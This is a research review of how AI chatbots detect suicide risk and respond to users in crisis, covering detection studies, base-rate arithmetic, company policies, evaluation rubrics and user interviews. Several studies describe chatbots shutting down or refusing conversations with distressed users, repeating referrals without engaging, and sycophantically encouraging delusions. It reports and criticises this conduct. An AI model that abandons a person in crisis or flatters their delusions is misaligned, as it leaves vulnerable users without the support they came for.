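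Moderation tools are also poor at judging how serious a risk is. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested OpenAI's moderation tool on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels, from a passing mention of the subject to a past or imminent attempt. The tool separated the two upper levels from the two lower ones fairly well, but it put too many posts in the most severe level. It scored 0.395 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms and gives every level equal weight. A language model whose instructions included clinical definitions of the levels, written by the same psychiatrist, scored 0.562, which is better but still far from reliable.

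The weakness has legal consequences in California, where Senate Bill 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Krishnan and colleagues argue that a proportionate response requires a severity rating rather than a yes-or-no flag.

### The model's own judgment

The language model that writes the replies can also judge whether the user is in danger. It reads the conversation along with the company's instructions, and can use context that a keyword list ignores. If it detects danger, it may use its next reply to ask about the user's safety, give a crisis number or decline to continue. It doesn't produce a risk score with a cutoff that the company could adjust, so the company can change the model's sensitivity only through training or instructions.

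*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human experts at recognizing a crisis. The researchers merged 12 public mental health datasets, including counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations, into a collection of 239,606 user inputs. Few inputs were labeled, and many of the labels were wrong, so the researchers discarded the labels and defined six categories of crisis. The table gives short versions of the definitions, mostly from the 2025 preprint, and the number of test inputs in each category.

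| Category | What the user expresses | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | Thoughts of wanting to die, passive or active | 380 |
| Anxiety crisis | A sudden, intense episode of anxiety or panic | 177 |
| Self-harm | Deliberate self-injury without a wish to die | 139 |
| Substance abuse or withdrawal | Acute distress over cravings, use or withdrawal | 77 |
| Violent thoughts | Recurring ideas or urges about harming others | 21 |
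| Risk-taking behaviors | Potentially high-risk behavior | 19 |
| No crisis | None of the above | 1,231 |

Four experts and three language models first sorted the same 206 inputs. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The best model, GPT-4o mini, had kappas of 0.538 to 0.780 with individual experts. These averaged 0.645, compared with an average of 0.553 between the experts themselves. GPT-4o mini then labeled the test set three times, and the researchers kept the 2,044 inputs on which at least two runs agreed.

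Most of the disagreement was about whether a message described a crisis. When one expert labeled a message an anxiety crisis, another labeled it no crisis 49.6% of the time. The model and an expert disagreed in this way 42.4% of the time. For risk-taking behaviors, the model and an expert disagreed in this way more often (52.1%) than two experts did (35.6%). Raters seldom confused the other categories, including suicidal ideation.

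A small model from 2024 could sort messages about as consistently as experts do, but agreement doesn't show that either the model or the experts were right about who was in danger. Clinicians face the same problem in person. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. A detector that relies on what users type can't find everyone who hides their intent.

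A model can more easily label a message as a crisis than notice its significance while answering it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models tended to answer indirect requests for dangerous information in a neutral, factual way, even though they could label the same messages as crises. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that eight widely used models also had trouble recognizing implied suicidal thoughts. A company can reduce this problem by having a model check separately whether the user is at risk before the chatbot replies.

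Whether a chatbot flags a user as in crisis depends on which model the company uses. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 checked the same 3,000 items for crises. All three agreed on about 93% of them, but Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The same words could therefore set off an alarm with one company's model but not with another's.

### Signs spread over many messages

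Joe Braidwood worried that Yara could miss a user's slow decline, and the same problem affects any system that scores each message separately.

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in scenarios where a teenager's symptoms emerged slowly. The chatbots often did well when a single message stated the problem clearly, but they missed signs scattered through a longer conversation, which the testers called "breadcrumbs". Companies have since replaced those models, so the results may overstate the problem today.

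Newer evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether statements contained suicidal ideation. The researchers inserted 400 statements at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. The models performed worse as the preceding conversation grew, up to 200 turns, while the clinicians' performance stayed level, with an average F1 score of 0.86. Eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed the clinicians at 200 turns.

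Kalinich and colleagues tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that what had been said earlier affected performance more than length did. Adversarial conversations caused the largest drop. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in therapy conversations but only 38% in adversarial ones. A company could therefore have the system repeat its safety instructions at intervals, which would cost little and help most in ordinary conversations.

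A model can also be erratic well before 200 turns. In the companion scenarios of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the standard deviation of GPT-4o's crisis-detection scores at the sixth and seventh turns was over five times that of GPT-5 mini's. An average score would not show this variation, nor would a test that ended after the first few turns.

The signs may also be spread over separate conversations, and a chatbot that keeps no memory between them cannot connect them. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. The system keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user writes on Monday that they want to die and on Thursday asks a question that would seem harmless by itself, ChatGPT can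 use Monday's note to recognize the possible danger and respond more carefully.

OpenAI tested its updates on internal scenarios designed to be difficult. In long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe responses rose by 50%. Across separate conversations, it rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. The tests measured the final response, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from better replies.

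In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The lower score matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary recorded a line from a user's short story as the user's own feeling, ChatGPT could become needlessly guarded, and the user wouldn't know why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the summaries.

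### Why most flags are false alarms

Because crises are rare, OpenAI's weekly count is uncertain, and a detector that does well in tests can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, if 0.15% of one million users are at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 1,350 users correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
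|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are at risk because, although the detector's error rate is low, it screens nearly a million users who are not at risk and only 1,500 who are. For at least half the flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the users who are not at risk. The flag is still useful, since a flagged user is about 80 times as likely to be at risk as the average user (12% compared with 0.15%).

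Tests usually hide how many of a chatbot's flags would be wrong in real use, because so many of the test messages describe crises. In the test set of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 18.6% of the inputs expressed suicidal ideation. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports a test of a health chatbot on 178 messages, 104 of which described a crisis. The chatbot missed about one crisis in six, but 98% of its flags were correct. It wrongly flagged about two of the other 74 messages, or 2.7%. If the error rates stayed the same but only 0.15% of users were at risk, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

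The proportion of flags that are correct is higher on an app where more people are in distress. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). The language model that Stamatis and colleagues used for their audit had flagged 11 of the 600, including all six, so just over half of its flags were correct. With so few cases, the true figure could be quite different.

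False alarms also accumulate when a system scores every message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, and its errors are independent. A user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week then has an almost 10% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Reporting the error rate per message can make a hard stop seem much rarer than it is for users who write a lot.

A user who sets off a false alarm may still be in distress. Some of the 9,985 people in the example would be grieving, panicking or having passing thoughts of death, and might welcome a crisis number. Others would be writing a crime novel or complaining about work.

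### How certain to be before acting

Whether a 12% chance is enough depends on what the system does next. Let *p* be the probability that a user is at risk. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *B* if the person is at risk and costs *C* if they are not. The expected gain is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, so the system should act when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

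Suppose that acting gives a person at risk 100 units of benefit. If showing a crisis number to a user who doesn't need it does 1 unit of harm by annoying them, the threshold for showing it is 1/101, or about 1%. If ending the conversation does 10 units of harm to a user who was not at risk, the threshold for ending it is 10/110, or about 9%. These values are invented, and reasonable people would choose different ones. But ending the conversation needs a higher threshold than only showing the number, because a falsely flagged user also loses the conversation.

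To use the formula, an operator needs real probabilities, and a classifier score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the user is at risk. To find the probability for each score, clinicians have to review conversations with different scores, including some that the system did not flag, and count how many at each score show real risk.

False alarms also take up staff time. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent conversations to psychologists if the auditing model had flagged them in at least one of its four runs. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so for December they required flags in at least three runs. The change probably caused them to miss few users at risk who had received no crisis resources, since none of the September conversations flagged in only one or two runs turned out to involve such a user.

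A higher threshold for a hard stop can leave people in danger without any response. Suppose 100 users each have a 5% chance of being at risk, so about five of them are. Referring all 100 produces 500 units of benefit and 95 of harm. Ending all 100 conversations produces the same benefit but 950 units of harm. Under the formula, an operator that can refer people without ending the conversation should refer all of them. If a hard stop is its only response, it should do nothing, and the five people in danger get no crisis number. The operator could lower the threshold to reach them, but then 95 others would lose their conversations.

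The calculation also assumes that a hard stop helps a person at risk as much as a referral does. If it helped only half as much, the threshold for a hard stop would rise to about 17%, above the 12% chance that the average flagged user in the example is at risk.

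## What companies say their chatbots do, and what tests find

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules against leaving a user who may be in danger. Other companies are less explicit, and some restrict the conversation, especially with teenagers. Outside testers have often found that chatbots don't behave as company policies would lead users to expect, though the results depend heavily on what each test counts as a good reply.

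Saltz and Leibowicz compared the published policies of six AI companies in February 2026. All except DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had a public policy on suicide and self-harm. Most gave users access to crisis resources, but they differed on how much more support the chatbot should offer. They were also less consistent in documenting how they detected users at risk and how they measured success.

### OpenAI's rule against quitting

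OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the first draft, from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources where applicable. It also told the model not to "change or quit the conversation". The October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), says the model should "never" do this, and adds that it should not diagnose users, recommend specific treatments or offer unrealistic reassurance.

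OpenAI's sample replies show how it interprets the rule. In one example, a user writes that they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone they trust, gives two crisis lines and praises the user for asking for help. It rejects a reply in which the model points out that it is not a therapist and gives a crisis number, one that tells the user there is much to live for, and one that changes the subject. The first rejected reply resembles a typical hard-stop message and contains a correct number, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think a number is enough.

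The approved reply doesn't ask whether the user is safe or what happened, and it ends without inviting them to say more. A model that imitated it would not have quit the conversation, but the user would have had to restart it. OpenAI had used the same text in the 2024 draft, and the October 2025 version still uses 988's former name, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline.

OpenAI made much bigger changes to its sample reply to a request for suicide methods. In 2024 the reply was a brief apology and refusal, followed by the start of a suggestion for people going through a difficult time. By October 2025 it was several paragraphs long, gave the 988 number and ended with an offer to listen. It is now more inviting than the sample reply to someone who only discloses suicidal thoughts. The difference matters because OpenAI said in 2024 that it intended the document to guide the people who create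 training data.

The newer version also covers indirect signs of risk. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could be used for self-harm. OpenAI wants the model to express concern and suggest a crisis line instead of answering, and rejects a reply that offers sympathy but still answers the question. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, said that the October update extended the self-harm section to signs of delusions and mania. When a user is distressed because they believe newscasters can read their thoughts, the approved reply suggests talking to a clinician and gives a crisis line in case they feel unsafe.

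Developers who build their own apps on OpenAI's models can override some of the rules for handling users in crisis. Nobody outside OpenAI can change the rules at the highest level, "root", which include the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm and the instruction to tell users in imminent danger to seek immediate help. But the rule against quitting the conversation is only a "user" level default, which developers can explicitly override. A mental health app could therefore run on the same model as ChatGPT and end the conversation when a user mentions suicide, even if ChatGPT wouldn't.

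The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it also runs classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. A user could therefore have a reply blocked even though the model had not withdrawn from the conversation.

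In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the general rules still apply to teenagers, which would include the rule against quitting. The model should also encourage teenagers to seek support from people they trust offline, and urge them to contact emergency or crisis services if the risk is imminent. OpenAI planned to treat users as under 18 by default when it couldn't tell their age, so some adults would get the teenage version too.

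OpenAI introduced a separate ChatGPT experience for teenagers in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, so it must support a teenager in distress without presenting itself as a friend. Trained staff also review flagged chats and may notify parents, eWeek reported in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

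### Claude and the option to end a conversation

Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end a conversation, a feature that other chatbot makers rarely describe. It introduced the feature for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The feature is meant for rare cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried several times to redirect them, or asks Claude to end the chat. Anthropic directs Claude not to use it when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

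This exception is narrower than OpenAI's rule because it covers only imminent risk, and many people with suicidal thoughts are not in immediate danger. A user with a passive wish to die who was also persistently abusive might fall outside it. But the chatbot must try redirection first, which makes ending the chat unlikely, and the user could immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message to continue from there. A filter that triggered a hard stop again in each new chat would be more restrictive.

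The exception also works only if the model recognizes the risk. People in crisis are sometimes hostile, and a model that mistakes their hostility for simple abuse could end the conversation. The last section's evidence on indirect signs suggests that this could happen, although Anthropic expects the tool to affect very few people.

Users can also lose access to Claude because of their age. Anthropic requires users of its consumer app to be at least 18, and it said in its December 2025 account of how it protects users that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. A 16-year-old who mentions their age while describing suicidal thoughts could therefore lose access for a reason unrelated to the crisis.

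### Google, Meta and the companion apps

Google's policy is harder to classify. Its guidelines for the Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm, which means refusing content. But Saltz and Leibowicz describe a stricter practice that would be a hard stop. They say Gemini redirects prompts with a high probability of self-harm to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation.

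Their own examples from February 2026 don't fully fit this description. When they asked about ways to self-harm without dying, Gemini gave a long reply that expressed sympathy, suggested safer ways to cope with intense feelings, and then mentioned crisis services. Asked a similar question, ChatGPT declined to give the information, asked whether the user was safe, and invited them to explain what was making the day so hard. One reply from each system can't establish how often it behaves this way, but Gemini did not always give only a crisis number.

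Meta has stricter rules for teenagers than for adults. In August 2025 it said it was training its AI not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers, and to guide them to expert resources instead. Teenagers can presumably keep talking to the AI about other things, but for someone who came to talk about suicidal thoughts, this may be little better than ending the chat. OpenAI's rules prohibit a similar response, in which the model says it is uncomfortable and proposes another subject.

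Meta also releases its Llama models for others to build on, together with Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm. Developers decide whether to use Llama Guard and what their app does when it flags something. As with OpenAI's default, which developers can override, the company that makes the app may have more influence on what a person in crisis sees than the company that made the model.

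In October 2024, Character.AI added a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they enter certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. Adults can close it and continue. A year later the company barred minors from open-ended chat with its characters, so minors should see the pop-up there only if they have given a false age.

The table sorts these policies, and those of the purpose-built apps Wysa and Ash, into the four responses defined at the start.

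| Chatbot | Stated policy or design | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Withhold dangerous details, give crisis resources, never quit the conversation | Referral while the conversation continues |
| Claude | Show a crisis banner; do not end chats with users who might be at imminent risk | Referral while the conversation continues |
| Gemini | Withhold self-harm instructions; redirect high-risk prompts to crisis resources | Hard stop as described, but a continued reply in at least one test |
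| Meta AI, for teenagers | Avoid the subject and direct the user to expert resources | Hard stop on one subject |
| Character.AI | Show adults a crisis pop-up; bar minors from open-ended chat | Referral for adults, no open-ended chat for minors |
| Wysa | Offer helplines, grounding exercises and a safety plan | Referral with structured exercises |
| Ash | Show a crisis banner while the chatbot replies | Referral while the conversation continues |

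No company promises in these policies to bring a crisis counselor into the chat. No company in the table openly favors continuing the conversation without a referral either, although some chatbots do so after a user declines one. xAI prohibits using its chatbot, Grok, to promote self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz note reports that Grok shares crisis resources inconsistently.

### How tests score a refusal

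Many general safety tests send a model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. That makes little sense when a user discloses suicidal thoughts without requesting anything. A test that counts refusal as success in these cases would give a perfect score to a chatbot that turned everyone away.

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health Disclosures* (Santos et al., 2025) presents a more detailed approach. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, four licensed mental health professionals defined five things a safe reply should do: explicitly acknowledge the risk, express empathy, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource and invite them to continue the conversation.

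The next table shows how the four invented replies to "Some nights I wish I could just not wake up" score under three methods. The last column uses a strict reading of the five behaviors, so a question like "Are you safe tonight?" does not count as explicitly acknowledging the risk.

| Reply | Refuses to help | Gives a crisis number | Safety behaviors out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Yes | Yes | 2 |
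| Referral while the conversation continues | No | Yes | 4 |
| Continued conversation without referral | No | No | 2 |
| Handover to a human | No | No | 1 |

A test that rewards refusal gives the hard stop the highest score. A test that looks only for a crisis number gives the same score to the hard stop and the reply that asks about the user's safety. Scoring all five behaviors separates those two, but the hard stop then ties with the reply that never mentions outside help. The hard stop encourages the user to seek help and names a resource, while the other reply expresses empathy and invites the user to talk. A total score would hide what each reply lacks, so testers should report each behavior separately.

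The handover scores worst, even though it is the only reply that offers to bring a counselor to the user. It gives no phone number and little sympathy, and the strict definitions give no credit for a person who is about to join the chat. Evaluators built such rubrics for chatbots that work alone, so a company that adds human support will need a test that gives credit for it.

Evaluators disagree about whether a chatbot should invite a user in crisis to keep talking. Santos and colleagues count the invitation as a safety behavior, but Common Sense Media, in its 2025 assessment, criticized follow-up questions and other features that keep teenagers talking during an acute crisis when they should be directed to human care. Both views are reasonable, because a chatbot that keeps talking can keep someone company while they decide whether to call, or it can become a substitute for calling. A test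 could distinguish these cases by checking, across more than one reply, whether the chatbot continues to encourage outside help.

*PsychEthicsBench* (2026) tested 14 language models with multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks based on Australian professional guidelines for psychologists and psychiatrists. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how ethically it behaved. Several models fine-tuned for mental health also did worse than the general models they were built from. Buyers therefore can't rely on a high refusal rate or a specialist label as a sign that a chatbot is safer.

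VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, rates whole conversations. One language model plays a user with a given background and level of risk, and talks to the chatbot over many turns. A second model then reads the transcript and judges whether the chatbot noticed the possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and was honest about the limits of an AI. A chatbot that makes a hard stop can do well on guiding the user to care, but it has little chance to ask about the risk or be supportive.

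In a 2026 validation study, Spring Health's researchers compared a language model's ratings of simulated conversations with clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. These results support using the model to compare chatbots cheaply and often, but they don't establish that simulated users behave like real people in crisis, or that a chatbot with a high score prevents harm.

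### Chatbots that shut conversations down

*Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression* (Heston, 2023) tested 25 counseling chatbots on FlowGPT, a public site where people share ready-made instructions for language models. All of them ran on GPT-3.5. Heston presented each one with a simulated patient whose condition got steadily worse, and recorded when the chatbot first recommended human help and when it ended the conversation.

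In one version, the patient's answers followed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. On average, the chatbots first recommended seeking help from a person at a score of 12, which indicates moderate depression, but did not shut down until 25, near the top of the severe range. Only two of the 25 chatbots mentioned a suicide hotline.

After shutting down the conversation, 22 of the 25 chatbots eventually resumed it when the simulated patient returned to a lower level of risk. A real user could learn to sound less suicidal to get a reply, which would make the risk harder to detect the next time.

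For *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) took public sessions between people seeking support and human peer counselors, and recreated them with a language model instructed to use cognitive behavioral therapy. Clinical psychologists then compared the two sets of sessions. The model followed the therapy's methods more closely than the peer counselors did, but it could end a session abruptly when sensitive words came up, whereas Heston's chatbots had mostly stopped after a long escalation.

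Neither result describes current products, because ChatGPT no longer runs on GPT-3.5 and companies have repeatedly retrained their models since. But the studies show that a chatbot can refuse service even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. FlowGPT's chatbots consisted largely of short instructions from members of the public, so the shutdowns probably came from the underlying model's safety training. A developer who wants an app to keep talking to users in crisis has to test whether the model will.

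The problem persisted in 2025. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar and colleagues, lists 15 ethical risks, including denying service on sensitive topics, responding indifferently to crises and failing to refer people to suitable resources.

### Audits of newer chatbots

In one of the broadest audits, *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots a fixed series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, in which a simulated user's risk increased. None met the researchers' full criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard and were rated marginal, and the other 14 were rated inadequate. Common faults were failing to provide emergency contact information and understanding context poorly.

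The result is alarming, but a chatbot could be supportive throughout and still fail because it didn't give a suitable emergency number. That is a real fault, and one of the easiest to fix. The result also describes the apps as they were in early 2025, and their makers may since have changed the underlying models without renaming the products. By contrast, every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026 made a referral in every conversation. The two studies used different methods and tested different chatbots, but together they suggest that giving some kind of referral has become normal for leading chatbots.

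Santos and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Grok 3 and Llama. The models' replies included many of the five safety behaviors, but few "consistently provided practical support or kept the conversation open", according to the study's findings as quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz. The chatbots could sound caring and name a hotline but give the user little reason to reply.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd et al., 2025) then used the same behaviors to evaluate OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in conversations with several turns. The more signs of suicide risk the user gave, the less likely the model was to invite further conversation. Judd and colleagues suggest that other language models may do the same. This is plausible, since companies train many models in similar ways, but a result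 from one research model can't show how ChatGPT or Claude behaves.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots answer harmless questions about suicide and decline dangerous ones. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, which produced 9,000 replies, and recorded whether each reply answered the question directly.

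ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions and never answered very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. Gemini's odds of giving a direct answer were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, while Claude's were about twice ChatGPT's. Gemini did not even answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year.

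The chatbots erred both by answering and by refusing. ChatGPT and Claude sometimes gave direct answers to questions about how lethal particular methods are, yet ChatGPT declined to answer directly when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. If a company tried to fix the first problem by making its chatbot refuse more often, it would make the second one worse. The company would need to teach the model which information is dangerous, and a single refusal rate can't show whether it has succeeded.

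The study's 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions, each asked without any earlier conversation. Repeating each question 100 times is a good way to test whether a chatbot is consistent, but it doesn't broaden the range of situations tested. The study also gives the same score to a curt refusal and a kind reply that withholds a dangerous fact, so it is much better evidence about refusing content than about refusing service. The companies have since replaced the models it tested.

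In their 2025 preprint, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether chatbots could recognize a crisis and rated their replies on a scale from harmful to fully appropriate. The models usually handled explicit disclosures well, but a small but significant share of replies was inappropriate or harmful. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, failed more often than the commercial ones. The researchers also criticized default replies that were formulaic and poorly tailored to the user's situation. A test that checked only for empathy and a hotline number could easily give such replies full marks.

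A chatbot can keep a conversation going and still respond unsafely. Moore and colleagues (2025; also summarized by Saltz and Leibowicz) found that models such as GPT-4o expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. They attribute the encouragement of delusions to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users. A useful audit therefore has to count both the conversations a chatbot abandons and those it continues but handles badly.

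### What companies report about themselves

Companies can test their newest models before outside researchers can, and can check the results against real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that replies that did not fully comply with the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations had fallen by 65% in recent real use after an update to GPT-5. Expert raters found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o in challenging mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, summarized the improvement as 65% to 80% across mental health topics.

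These percentages differ because they are based on different models, conversations and rating methods. OpenAI's results on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm are easier to interpret because it also reported the previous model's score. In an automated evaluation, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. The share of unsatisfactory replies therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. By May 2026, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, so these results are also out of date.

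Anthropic's results from December 2025 show that Claude's handling of risk depends on the length and history of a conversation. When a single message showed clear risk, Anthropic's newest models at the time responded appropriately in more than 98% of cases. In longer simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 86% and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. For these conversations, Anthropic assessed whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. It also marked Claude down for refusing too much or revealing too much, so refusing to continue would not automatically have counted as appropriate.

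Anthropic then ran a harder test using real conversations that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and newer models took over partway through. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Correcting a conversation that has already gone wrong is harder for a model than starting well. This test is closer than the single-message test to the experience of someone who returns to the same long chat night after night.

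The companies deserve credit for publishing figures that show their models failing. But each company writes its own standards, chooses its own conversations and decides which results to release, so comparing OpenAI's 91% with Anthropic's 86% doesn't show which chatbot is safer. At Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, participants from AI companies, mental health organizations and research groups broadly agreed that companies measuring their own systems against their own rubrics is not enough, and they made a shared benchmark a near-term priority. Since August, OpenAI has added tests for users under 18, including tests on self-harm, to the technical reports that accompany its models, but other companies have no obligation to use the same tests.

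## What a refusal does to the person who receives it

Most audits rate only what a chatbot writes. Few researchers have asked users how a refusal affected them, and those who did used interviews and small surveys. Users described shame, anger and fear of being watched, though a few later decided that the chatbot had been right to refuse.

### How users and clinicians rate refusals

The fullest account is *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used language models for mental health support, and 21 mental health professionals, mostly therapists, counselors, psychiatrists and psychologists. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six of the 32 users and ten of the professionals.

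In the survey, participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. The professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and the users' 3.64. Across both groups, participants on average expected a refusal to be slightly harmful within the same day (3.49) and close to neutral over days, weeks or longer (4.07).

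Ratings varied widely within both groups. The standard deviation was 1.92 among users and 1.70 among professionals, so many ratings fell well above or below neutral. The gap of 0.43 points between the groups' averages is small by comparison. If each participant had given one rating, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.5, so chance could easily have produced it. The groups also rated different cases, because users got scenarios that matched their own use of chatbots and professionals got random ones. The survey is therefore weak evidence that clinicians approve of refusals more than users do.

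Tang and colleagues took their scenarios from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe refusals that upset them, and this probably lowered the ratings. Many of the refusals had nothing to do with suicide. In one that came up in the interviews, a user wanted help with an angry letter after an online argument, and in another, a user asked where to find an illegal drug. The researchers also counted replies that change the subject as refusals. The long-term ratings are predictions, since nobody checked on the users weeks later.

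### Hard and soft refusals

The users in the interviews distinguished two kinds of refusal. A hard refusal is a plain message such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," and its most extreme form is a hard stop. A soft refusal steers the user to another topic while the conversation seems to continue.

One user with a disability talks to chatbots partly to save her energy for the people in her life. Her first hard refusals made her feel ashamed, as if she had done something wrong. Yet she came to prefer them to soft refusals, which bury stock phrases in paragraphs that seem to continue the conversation. Hard refusals were "easy to identify", and she knew at once that something she had written had triggered them. She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but over time she learned to spot the stock phrases and felt that they polluted "the voice of the thing that's supposed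 to support you".

Her preference is a good argument for being open about a chatbot's limits, but not for ending conversations. A chatbot can say plainly that it won't discuss one thing and keep talking about everything else. Someone who gets a soft refusal after mentioning suicide may be worse off in one respect than someone who gets a hard one, because they may not realize they need to look for help elsewhere.

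### Losing support in the middle of a crisis

People often turn to a chatbot when nobody else is available. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when friends are asleep and therapists' offices are closed. One of their respondents had no support besides a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him, so a refusal would have ended the only conversation that person felt able to have.

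In early 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used generative chatbots for their mental health (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024). Most said the chatbots had improved their lives. But a majority had also run into safety guardrails that they found disrupted the support, such as scripted warnings about the limits of AI or suggestions to see a professional. Li, an 18-year-old in Britain, described showing strong emotion and being rejected: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Such rejections were the closest anyone in the study came to reporting harm.

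Another participant, Anna, told a chatbot that she was depressed and didn't know what to do. It kept telling her to speak to a professional. She replied that she had already called a local crisis line and it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept repeating that it was only an AI. It never ended the conversation, but repeating a referral and offering nothing else gives the user as little to respond to as ending the conversation would. Some chatbots still do this. When Nepal and colleagues had a simulated user turn down outside help, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies, while the other three did so less often and repeated referrals the longest.

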